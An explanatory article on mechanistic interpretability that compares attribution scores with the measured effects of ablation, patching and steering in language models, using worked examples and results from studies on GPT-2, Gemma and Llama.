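# When attribution rankings and causal intervention effects disagree in sign or size

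## What attribution scores and interventions measure

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability divide a language model into components and score each one for how much it contributed to some output. They then alter the high-scoring components to see whether the output changes. The scores are called attributions, and the alterations are called interventions. The two often disagree. Removing a top-ranked component may have no effect, or it may push the output opposite to the predicted direction. The disagreement can come from an error in the score, from the way the model responds to the intervention, or from comparing two numbers that measure different things. Telling these cases apart requires knowing exactly what each number measures.

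### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it, so at any depth the stream equals the starting encoding plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Without that sum, it would make little sense to speak of one component's contribution.

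Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word assigns weights to the earlier words and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the last word's stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the final layer, the model rescales the stream (normalisation) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities, so a gap of 3.56 between two logits makes one token about 35 times as probable as the other.

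The figure of 3.56 comes from indirect object identification, the field's standard test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) still use the task in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

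### Features

Single neurons make awkward units of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations at one place in the model. Its first layer turns the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its second layer rebuilds the vector from that list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as a sum:

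activation vector = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a fixed direction of length one, and each f measures how active that direction is on the current token. The error is the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small research model, there were 64 times as many directions as the vector had entries, and the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance.

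A feature is one of these directions, treated as a single unit of computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that many papers use "latent" instead, since "feature" has several other meanings. A transcoder is built like an autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore describe how the layer turns its input into its output, while an autoencoder's features describe the activations at a single point in the model. Attribution graphs, which map the features that contribute to one particular output, usually consist of transcoder features.

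Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and influence its expression. Training an autoencoder does not guarantee that influence, because the standard objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and ignores each feature's effect on the model's output. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. Researchers therefore still need to test whether a learned direction has the causal effect the definition requires.

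### Three families of score

Activation-based scores measure how strongly a feature accompanies a behaviour. A researcher collects prompts on which the behaviour does and does not occur, records the activations, and ranks the features by correlation, difference in average activation, a statistical test, or the coefficient of a linear probe (a simple regression from activation to output). Researchers usually then keep the top few features, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes. None of these scores depends on what later layers do with the feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly objects that naming a feature after the texts that activate it most relies on evidence that is only correlational. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe the problem as using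 observational methods to discover features that are then used for interventions.

Direct contribution relies on the final residual stream being a sum of component outputs. The logits are almost a sum too, but the last normalisation divides the stream by its own spread, which depends on every component. Direct logit attribution, in the version that *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes, fixes this divisor at its value from the ordinary run. A component's contribution to a token's logit is then the dot product of its rescaled output and the token's unembedding vector, and the contributions add up approximately to the logit.

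This score leaves out everything that later components do in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses terms from causal inference to make the distinction. Multiplying a component's output by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect, while removing the component and recomputing everything after it gives its total effect. The indirect effect can cancel or outweigh the direct effect, so the total may be zero or have the opposite sign, as *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) points out.

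Gradient attribution predicts the result of a specific change. Write M for the output of interest, such as the logit difference, a for the present activation and a′ for the value that will replace it. The score is the gradient times the change in activation:

predicted change in M = (gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a)

For a feature whose activation moves from f to f′ along its direction v, this becomes (f′ − f) times the slope of M along v. Unlike direct contribution, the gradient includes indirect routes through all the later layers, though only at their current slopes. When a′ comes from a contrasting prompt, the method is called attribution patching. The prediction is exact if M is linear between a and a′, and approximate otherwise.

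The formula requires a baseline a′, so a gradient score applies only to one particular change, and its definition is incomplete if the baseline isn't reported. More generally, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when a method credits a prediction to the parts of a model's input, the result has a meaning only relative to a reference, which authors often leave unstated.

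### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, its average, or a value from another prompt. For features, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes the usual method, which subtracts the feature's activation times its direction from the residual stream and then runs the rest of the forward pass. This leaves the other features and the autoencoder's error unchanged at that layer. Ablation tests whether the model was relying on the feature for this output.

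Ablation is an imprecise test, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". To answer "Rome", the model has to carry forward the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark, and the fact that a location should come next. Ablating an activation that holds any of these can make the model fail to answer "Rome", but that failure alone does not show which one was lost.

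Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value, and measures how much the output changes. With "The Louvre is in" as the source, the language and sentence form stay fixed and only the landmark changes. In the indirect object task, changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the correct answer while both names keep their positions, whereas replacing every name with a new one detects all the components involved. Patching therefore tests whether a component carries the difference between the two chosen prompts, and a component that plays the same necessary role in both will show no effect. Patching a value from the altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the component was necessary, while patching in the other direction tests whether restoring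 it is enough to bring the behaviour back.

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, usually to get more of some behaviour. It tests whether pushing along that direction moves the output, whether or not the feature was already active. Zero-ablating an inactive feature changes nothing because there is nothing to subtract, but steering the same feature on the same prompt may change the output a great deal. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, a steering edit is the same on every prompt, while an ablation edit scales with the feature's activation. A feature can be called a causal lever if deliberately changing it reliably moves the output in the expected direction, and it can pass that test under steering without having played any part in the original answer.

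### A sign convention, and a case where the predictions hold

Papers differ in the sign they give the same result. Marks and colleagues define an effect as the output after patching minus the output before. Barez and colleagues define it as the original output minus the patched one, so a component gets a positive score when removing it does harm. Either convention works, but mixing them causes sign errors. It is safer to use "after minus before" for both the prediction and the measurement, and to compare the two only under the same intervention.

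A toy model with two components, a and b, illustrates the convention. Its output is 2a − b, which equals −1 when a = 1 and b = 3. The direct contributions are +2 from a and −3 from b. The gradients are 2 with respect to a and −1 with respect to b.

| Intervention | Change in activation | Predicted change (gradient × change) | New output | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a to zero | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
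| Set b to zero | −3 | +3 | +2 | +3 |
| Set b to its average, say 5 | +2 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Steer a upwards by 4 | +4 | +8 | +7 | +8 |

Every prediction is exact. Direct contribution also gives the right answers once its sign is flipped, because removing a contribution of −3 changes the output by +3. If removing a component with a negative score raises the output, the result agrees with the score. Wang and colleagues interpreted their results this way. When they patched the direct paths from individual heads to the output, three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head) produced large drops in the logit difference, and two others (10.7 and 11.10) produced large rises. They concluded that the first three contribute positively and the other two negatively.

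In the third row of the table, setting b to zero raises the output by 3, while setting it to its average on the same prompt lowers the output by 2. The gradient formula predicted both effects. Someone who took the score of −3 to mean that any ablation of b would raise the output would report a sign failure here, but only because they compared a score for zero ablation with the effect of mean ablation.

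Activation-based scores, by contrast, can go wrong even in this model. Suppose that b equals 3a on every natural prompt. The output is then 2a − 3a = −a, which is perfectly negatively correlated with a. If a and b only share a common cause, zeroing a when a = 1 leaves b at 3 and lowers the output from −1 to −3, the opposite of what the correlation suggests. If the model instead computes b from a, zeroing a also zeroes b, and the output rises from −1 to 0. Natural prompts produce identical activations and outputs in the two cases, so no amount of correlational data from them can distinguish the two.

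The second version also shows how direct contribution fails. The score for a is still +2, which predicts a change of −2, but the measured change is +1. The gradient gives the correct prediction because it includes the route through b. The slope is 2 − 3 = −1 and the activation changes by −1, so the predicted change is +1. In real transformers, gradient predictions can also be wrong. The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, but attention weights, normalisation and the nonlinear functions in MLP layers make the relationship nonlinear. Later components may also hold a copy of what an ablation removes, or change their output to compensate.

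### Disagreements of sign, size and rank

A sign disagreement occurs when the predicted and measured changes under the same stated intervention have opposite signs. A size disagreement occurs when the signs match but the magnitudes differ enough to change the ranking or the conclusion, as when the predicted change is +2 and the measured change is +0.1. A rank disagreement is a difference between two orderings of the same features, either between a score and measured effects or between two scores.

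Attribution scores can predict the ranking of effects correctly while getting their sizes or signs wrong, and vice versa. If every prediction is twice the measured effect, the ranking is perfect but all the sizes are wrong. If two features have nearly equal effects, a tiny error can swap their ranks, but the swap doesn't matter. A small error can also flip the sign of an effect close to zero, so the share of correct signs in a study depends on whether it includes features with almost no effect. The ranking itself depends on how effects are sorted. In the toy model, b ranks above a by magnitude but below it when effects are sorted from most positive to most negative. Zhang and colleagues sensibly report more than one measure, including the average absolute error of the estimates and the share of the ten largest true effects that the estimates recover.

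Attribution scores from different methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods for attributing predictions to inputs, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That number does not carry over to internal features, but it is a good reason not to assume that there is a single attribution ranking.

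Researchers use attribution scores instead of intervening on everything because each intervention needs its own run of the model. Intervening on each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small is practical, but features can be far more numerous. With 100 active features per token and layer, a prompt of 100 tokens and autoencoders at 30 layers, there are 300,000 candidates to ablate. *AtP* (2024) puts the number of candidate nodes in the largest models in the billions. Attribution patching scores all the candidates on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass.

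Researchers therefore usually score every component with a method that takes little compute, then intervene directly on a short list. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes this procedure and treats checking the largest estimates first as a strong baseline, which is reasonable when compute is limited. The interventions reveal which components on the list the score overrated, but a component that the score underrates never reaches the list, so nobody measures its effect.

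## Features that track a behaviour without driving it

When intervening on a top-ranked feature does little to change a behaviour, the most common reason is probably that the features were ranked by association. A feature can be active whenever a model shows the behaviour and still have little effect on it.

Guo and colleagues give an example from Google's Gemma-2-9B. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The researchers selected and ranked 39 features for this task with FDFI, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature's activation helps to predict the output across natural prompts. Zero-ablating the top-ranked feature barely raised the probability, to 0.353. Zero-ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both effects.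 In standardised units of log-probability, the predicted changes were 0.012 and 0.224, and the measured changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

The example is only an illustration, because Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient-selected features to do better. They chose two other prompts by the same rule, and the contrast was much smaller in those. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 on a prompt about Lebanon and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 on a prompt about Italy, while ablating the first-ranked feature had almost no effect on either.

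### How often probe predictions fail

The main experiment covers GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each has a sparse autoencoder at one layer, with 16,384 to 131,072 features. The eleven tasks include recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, identifying indirect objects, and adding or subtracting two-digit numbers. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts, then computed gradients and ran interventions on 1,755 others. The output is the log-probability of the correct answer, standardised within each task.

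Correlations and FDFI scores rank features but do not predict how far the output will move when a feature is ablated. To predict this from observational data, the researchers fitted a linear probe for each feature, regressing the output on how strongly the feature's direction was present at the prompt's last token. The probe's prediction is the fitted slope times the change in that strength under ablation. They fitted the probes only within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. A probe fitted to a whole task would mostly have measured differences between answers and prompt lengths, which made up 63 to 82% of the slope in the median case.

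They compared both kinds of prediction with the measured effects of ablating one feature at a time:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe | Correlation with measured effect, gradient | Correlation with measured effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
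| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The sign columns cover only ablations that had some effect. The probes got the sign right in just 17 to 35% of these, largely because they often predicted no effect. Outright reversals were less common. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. They also compared the probe's prediction with the gradient's for each pairing of a feature and a task. The two had the same sign in 217 of the 331 pairs where neither prediction was negligible.

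On the two Gemma models, nearly all the signs predicted by the gradient were right, but its predictions correlated with the measured effects at only about 0.6, so a ranking by predicted size would contain many errors.

When probes predict an effect, they usually predict one that is far too large. The researchers steered along the FDFI-selected directions, where the gradient attribution was typically 3 to 5% of the probe's slope. They then deliberately picked the features with the largest slopes, which were about 130 to 400 times the measured steering effect and had the opposite sign for 21 to 50% of features, depending on the model. Some of those reversals come from noise in the estimated slopes, but signs also differed in 22 of the 80 cases where both the slope and the gradient attribution were clearly different from zero. The gradient had the correct sign in all 380 cases tested, though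 the steering was very weak, with a median relative change in the answer's probability below 0.1%.

### Why activations alone do not determine the effect

Better statistics would not necessarily fix this. In the toy model where b always equalled 3a, every natural activation lies on one line. Changing a alone moves the activation off that line, so correlations could not be used to predict the effect. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this point, which is easiest to follow with two prompts.

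Let x₁ and x₂ be the activations on the two prompts, and let F be the function that turns activations into the output. Pick a direction v at right angles to x₁ − x₂, and define a family of alternative functions, one for each number t:

Fₜ(x) = F(x) + t · v·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero on both prompts, so Fₜ and F give identical outputs there, and every correlation, significance test and probe computed from those prompts is also identical. But steering by ε along v changes the output by an extra εt under Fₜ. Since t can be any number, the same data are compatible with a steering effect of any size and either sign.

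For more prompts, let V be the space spanned by the differences between the observed activations. If the average change an intervention makes lies even partly outside V, observational data cannot determine its effect without further assumptions about F. In the experiments, each group contained at most eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions, while the activations had hundreds or thousands of dimensions at every token. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the steering change lay outside V.

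The theorem shows only that a ranking based on activations can be wrong, not that it must be. Its proof allows alternative functions that may not resemble any trained network, and a larger, more varied set of prompts would span more directions. Researchers also have the network itself, so they can compute the slope of F in every direction with one backward pass, including directions that natural prompts never cover.

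### Three sources of the gap

With gradients available, Guo and colleagues can split the gap between the two predictions into three parts. Write ρ for the probe's prediction and α for the gradient attribution, averaged over prompts. Let ū be the average change that the intervention makes to the activations, and γ the average gradient. Finally, let v now stand for the change in all the activations that usually accompanies the same shift in the feature across natural prompts. Then

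ρ − α = s + c − e

where

- s = ρ − v·γ. This part compares a slope fitted across prompts with the model's average local slope. It vanishes if the output is linear in the activations.
- c = (v − ū)·γ. On natural prompts other things change along with the feature, and the intervention leaves them alone. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.
- e = the average of (change − ū)·(gradient − γ). It is nonzero when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together from prompt to prompt, so it is zero for steering but can be large for ablation.

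The identity follows from the definitions, because α = ū·γ + e. Guo and colleagues illustrate each part with a small example. The last column below adds the actual average change that the intervention would produce.

| Natural activations | Output | Intervention | Probe predicts | Gradient predicts | Actual average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | +1 | +3 | +4 |
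| two coordinates, always equal | the second coordinate | add 1 to the first | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to zero | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the second row, the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly but has no influence on it, which is the classic case of a feature that tracks a behaviour without driving it. In the third row, the probe happens to be right, and the gradient is off by a factor of two because the output is curved. So the decomposition explains how far a probe is from the gradient's estimate, which can itself be wrong.

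In the experiments, much of the gap under ablation came from where a feature was active. For 37% of the selected pairs on GPT-2, and about 29% on the Gemma models, the gradient gave a noticeable effect while the probe predicted little or none. Almost none of these features were ever active at the last token, the only position the probe used. On Llama-3.1-8B the share was 4% of only 23 pairs. Averaging the activations over all positions reduced such cases to 2% or fewer, but the new probes still overstated the effects, and the sign of their predictions differed from the gradient's in 16 to 54% of cases.

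The covariance e matters because features are sparse. When a feature is zero on most prompts, its average activation describes few prompts well. Depending on the model, including e reversed the sign of the estimated ablation effect for 4 to 26% of pairs. Including e means computing gradient times change on each prompt before averaging. Using an average gradient instead roughly doubled the error on GPT-2, from 0.026 to 0.054.

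### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains more concretely why activations mislead. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input text, while others mainly raise the probability of particular words in the output. Researchers who choose features by looking at the texts that activate them will tend to find the first kind.

The paper defines a score for each role. Both start by multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, after normalisation, and listing the 20 tokens with the highest values. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature by ten times the largest feature activation present. They then take the best-placed token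 from the list and compute

P = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P after the intervention minus P before it.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

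A layer 8 feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It is active on the word "primary", which also tops its token list, but moderate amplification did not steer the model towards that word. Strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A layer 22 feature with the opposite profile (input score 0, output score 0.81) has a token list full of variants of "hair", and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The few features that scored high on both behaved more like the layer 8 feature. For example, amplifying one whose top token is "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

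To test the scores, the researchers generated 50 short texts with each feature and counted how many tokens from its list appeared. The average over all features was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random made no difference. The filter also raised the average within the late layers alone, from about 0.8 to the same range, so picking late layers doesn't fully explain the gain.

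Arad and colleagues claim that filtering makes steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They compare their filtered scores, 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with the 0.191 and 0.140 that the benchmark's creators had published for autoencoder features. When they reran the benchmark without a filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt, without steering, scored above 1.07 at both layers.

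The output score comes from a small steering experiment, and the text-generation test counts the same tokens that define the score. The result therefore shows that one intervention predicts another much better than activations do, but it doesn't test gradient scores.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used gradients to choose their steering features because the features that correlate best with a concept tend to detect it rather than drive the output. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then examined autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By correlational measures, most features corresponded to a single concept, although each concept involved many features. Steering nevertheless generally changed several concepts at once. A gradient score can identify a feature that changes the intended output, but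 a high score for one output does not indicate what else the feature will change.

### Scores that explain a probe instead of the model

A gradient can also be taken of the wrong quantity. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found only weak agreement between attribution scores and interventions on autoencoder features, which at first seems to contradict the gradient results above.

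SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs using Shapley values, which give each input its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran one-sentence film reviews through GPT-2 small and recorded the activations of 32,768 autoencoder features at layer 7 on the last token. They trained two probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones, a logistic regression with 76% accuracy and a small neural network with 74%. They then scored the features with SHAP and two gradient-based methods. To test the scores, they steered or ablated features inside GPT-2 and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

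The scores describe the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately because researchers usually want explanations of the language model. But a probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2's later layers ignore, in which case even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail the test. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, took the gradient of the same output they later measured.

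In the main comparison of 116 features, SHAP scores correlated modestly with the size of steering effects, at 0.26 for the logistic regression and 0.28 for the neural network. With signs included, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The logistic regression's raw weights matched the direction of the effects better, with a correlation of 0.41. For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but agreement among methods that explain the same probe is not evidence that their scores describe the model.

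The failure on direction has a partly arithmetical explanation. For a linear probe, all three methods reduce to the feature's weight times the difference between its activation and its average in a background sample. Averaged over many sentences, the score becomes

weight × (average activation in 2,000 test sentences − average activation in 100 background sentences)

Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between them should be close to zero, and its sign depends mostly on which sentences ended up in which sample. One would therefore expect a near-zero correlation with signed effects even if the probe matched GPT-2 exactly. Steering adds a positive amount to each feature, so the relevant quantity is the slope, which for a linear probe is the weight.

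Scores computed for each sentence avoid this averaging. Among features active on the sentence, these scores correlated weakly but positively with signed ablation effects (0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network). The averaged scores correlated negatively with those effects (−0.31 and −0.44, respectively).

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the per-sentence scores identified the features that had changed with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion shifts many features slightly, so none stands out.

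### One feature, different effects on different prompts

Even a feature that does influence the output may not have one fixed effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this by removing each feature on up to 64 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the changes in the logits of every token in the vocabulary as a vector, then checked whether the vectors for a feature pointed the same way. They used three types of autoencoder, all at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

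The study distinguishes features tied to stored facts, such as the country a city belongs to, from features involved in operations like copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Of the 10,632 factual features with enough data to analyse, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in a single direction. About a fifth had effects confined to a few directions, and most showed no clear pattern. Of the 239 operation features, counting a feature again for each task in which it appeared, only three had a single direction.

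A copying feature does the same job in every prompt, but the token it affects changes. Removing it lowers the logit of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the logit of "car" when the word is "car". When Hoang and colleagues removed nine copying features together in a word-classification task, accuracy on previously correct prompts fell from 100% to 18%, compared with an average of 94% when they removed nine comparably active features instead.

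Whether such a feature has a causal effect therefore depends on which output is measured. It may reliably support the correct answer without consistently affecting any particular word. A researcher who measures the logit of one fixed token across prompts would see a large effect on one prompt and none on the next, and might mistake this for an error in the attribution score.

Hoang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering sometimes pushed the output against the intended direction. In their own data, only 14 of the 10,632 factual features and none of the operation features reversed cleanly, meaning that their effects lay along one line but pointed in opposite directions on different prompts. Many features had no classifiable pattern, so reversals on a particular token could still be common among them. For this model, at least, the typical problem is that a feature's effect differs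 in kind from prompt to prompt, which a single score per feature cannot represent.

### Ranking by gradient instead

The evidence favours using the gradient of an output to find features that will change it. Guo and colleagues compared rankings in 28 combinations of model and task. For steering by one standard deviation, the gradient ranked the feature with the strongest response first in all 28. FDFI did so in 4 and the probe slope in 2, while random choice would do so in about 3.

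They also selected sets of up to ten features and ablated each set on prompts not used in the selection. The gradient-selected sets had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by differences in average activation in 24 combinations and by FDFI in 23, though the advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. The comparison favours the gradient, because the researchers built its sets to maximise the predicted ablation effect, which is nearly the quantity they then measured. Activation-based statistics are still a reasonable way to find candidates to test.

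The evidence for gradients is strongest for small changes to one feature at a time, and it comes from models of up to 9 billion parameters, with one layer tested in each. When the researchers steered by a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient ranked the strongest feature first in 16 of the 28 combinations. At five times that amount, it did so in 5. Gradient predictions can also fail when several features are changed together. On the prompt about Italy, the predictions for single features were accurate to within about 0.002 standardised units. When Guo and colleagues ablated ten gradient-selected features at once, the summed predictions gave a rise of 0.316, but the measured log-probability fell by 0.066.

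## Gradient estimates and the effect of a real change

Gradient attribution assumes that the slope of the output at the current activation stays constant up to the new value. This approximation was accurate enough to get most signs right in Guo and colleagues' tests on single features, but ablation and patching can move an activation far from its current value. If the slope changes over that distance, the estimate may be too large, too small or of the wrong sign.

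### The error in a linear estimate

Let δ = a′ − a be the change in activation. A Taylor expansion of the output around a gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient at a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. The gradient estimate is g·δ, so

true effect − gradient estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

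Halving the change halves the gradient estimate but divides the curvature term by four, which is why gradient estimates are more accurate for small changes. The remainder shrinks even faster. Zhang and Wang show that it is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian can change between a and a′.

A gradient estimate can have the wrong sign. If M(a) = 4a − 3a² and a changes from 1 to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. The slope is 4 − 6a, which equals −2 at a = 1, and multiplying it by the change of −1 gives a prediction of +2. The second derivative is −6 everywhere, so the curvature term is ½ × (−1)² × (−6) = −3. Adding this term to the prediction gives 2 − 3 = −1, which is exact because a quadratic has no higher-order terms.

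The gradient estimate is wrong here because the output peaks at a = 2/3. Lowering the activation slightly from a = 1 raises the output. As the activation is lowered all the way to zero, the output rises until a = 2/3 and then falls.

Zhang and Wang turn the comparison between the two terms into a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| ÷ (2 |g·δ|)

In the example, R = 6 ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.5. When the remainder is negligible, the true effect equals the estimate times 1 + R if the curvature term has the same sign as the estimate, and times 1 − R if it has the opposite sign. The true effect and the estimate therefore differ in sign only if the curvature term and the estimate have opposite signs and R is above 1. With R = 1.5, the true effect is −0.5 times the estimate if those signs are opposite, as they are here, and 2.5 times the estimate if they are the same.

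### Early results with attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) introduced the method as a fast way to generate hypotheses. Nanda estimated that it would be 30,000 times faster than separately patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda argued that it should be accurate because two well-matched prompts differ in one detail, so swapping a single activation between them should be a small change.

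On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the estimates matched real patching well for attention heads and most whole-layer outputs, but poorly for the full residual stream and the first MLP layer. Patching the residual stream replaces the entire vector, which is not a small change because normalisation makes the size of any change relative to that vector. The first MLP layer acts largely as an extension of the token embedding. Since there are only about 50,000 possible tokens, Nanda saw little reason to expect linear behaviour between two of them.

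Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to the connections between components and kept those with the largest absolute estimates. Averaged over three tasks, this recovered human-identified circuits better than a much slower method based on activation patching. But the estimates were inaccurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, a straight-line fit between estimated and measured effects had an R² of only 0.27 and a slope of 0.531.

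Syed and colleagues read the slope as evidence that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That probably overstates the inflation. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so a slope of about half means that the estimated and measured effects are about equally spread out, and scatter alone would produce that slope.

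The largest estimates were too high. When the researchers moved the corresponding activations gradually from their values on one prompt to their values on the other, the output followed a concave curve, so the slope at the start overstated the final change. For the most extreme connection, patching raised the logit difference only slightly, so the estimate had the right sign but was far too large.

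They also pointed out that the method cannot work when the output is KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so the unaltered model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. All the scores are therefore zero, and the whole effect is in the curvature and remainder terms.

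### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

*AtP* identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. An attention head scores each earlier position and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. If only one position's score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

Suppose an attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and a patch lowers the score s from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The slope at s = 6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is −0.015, about 1/34 of the true change. If the patch instead raises s from 0 to 6, the slope at the starting point is 0.25 and the gradient estimate is a rise of 1.5. That is three times the true change and more than the maximum attention weight of 1. The same two prompts can therefore give an underestimate or an overestimate,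 depending on which one the researcher starts from.

Adding the curvature term barely improves the prediction in the saturated case, because the curve's slope and curvature are both small there. The corrected prediction is −0.059, still about eight times too small. The reliability score of about 3 would at least indicate that the prediction may be unreliable.

*AtP* fixes this by no longer approximating the softmax. For each patched query or key (the vectors from which a head computes its scores), it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only from the weights onwards. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking for a city's country, this change accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

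The other cause is cancellation. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient estimate of either one can cause a large relative error in their sum. Suppose the direct effect on the output is +10 and the indirect effect through later layers is −9.5, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. If it overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −0.45, which has the wrong sign.

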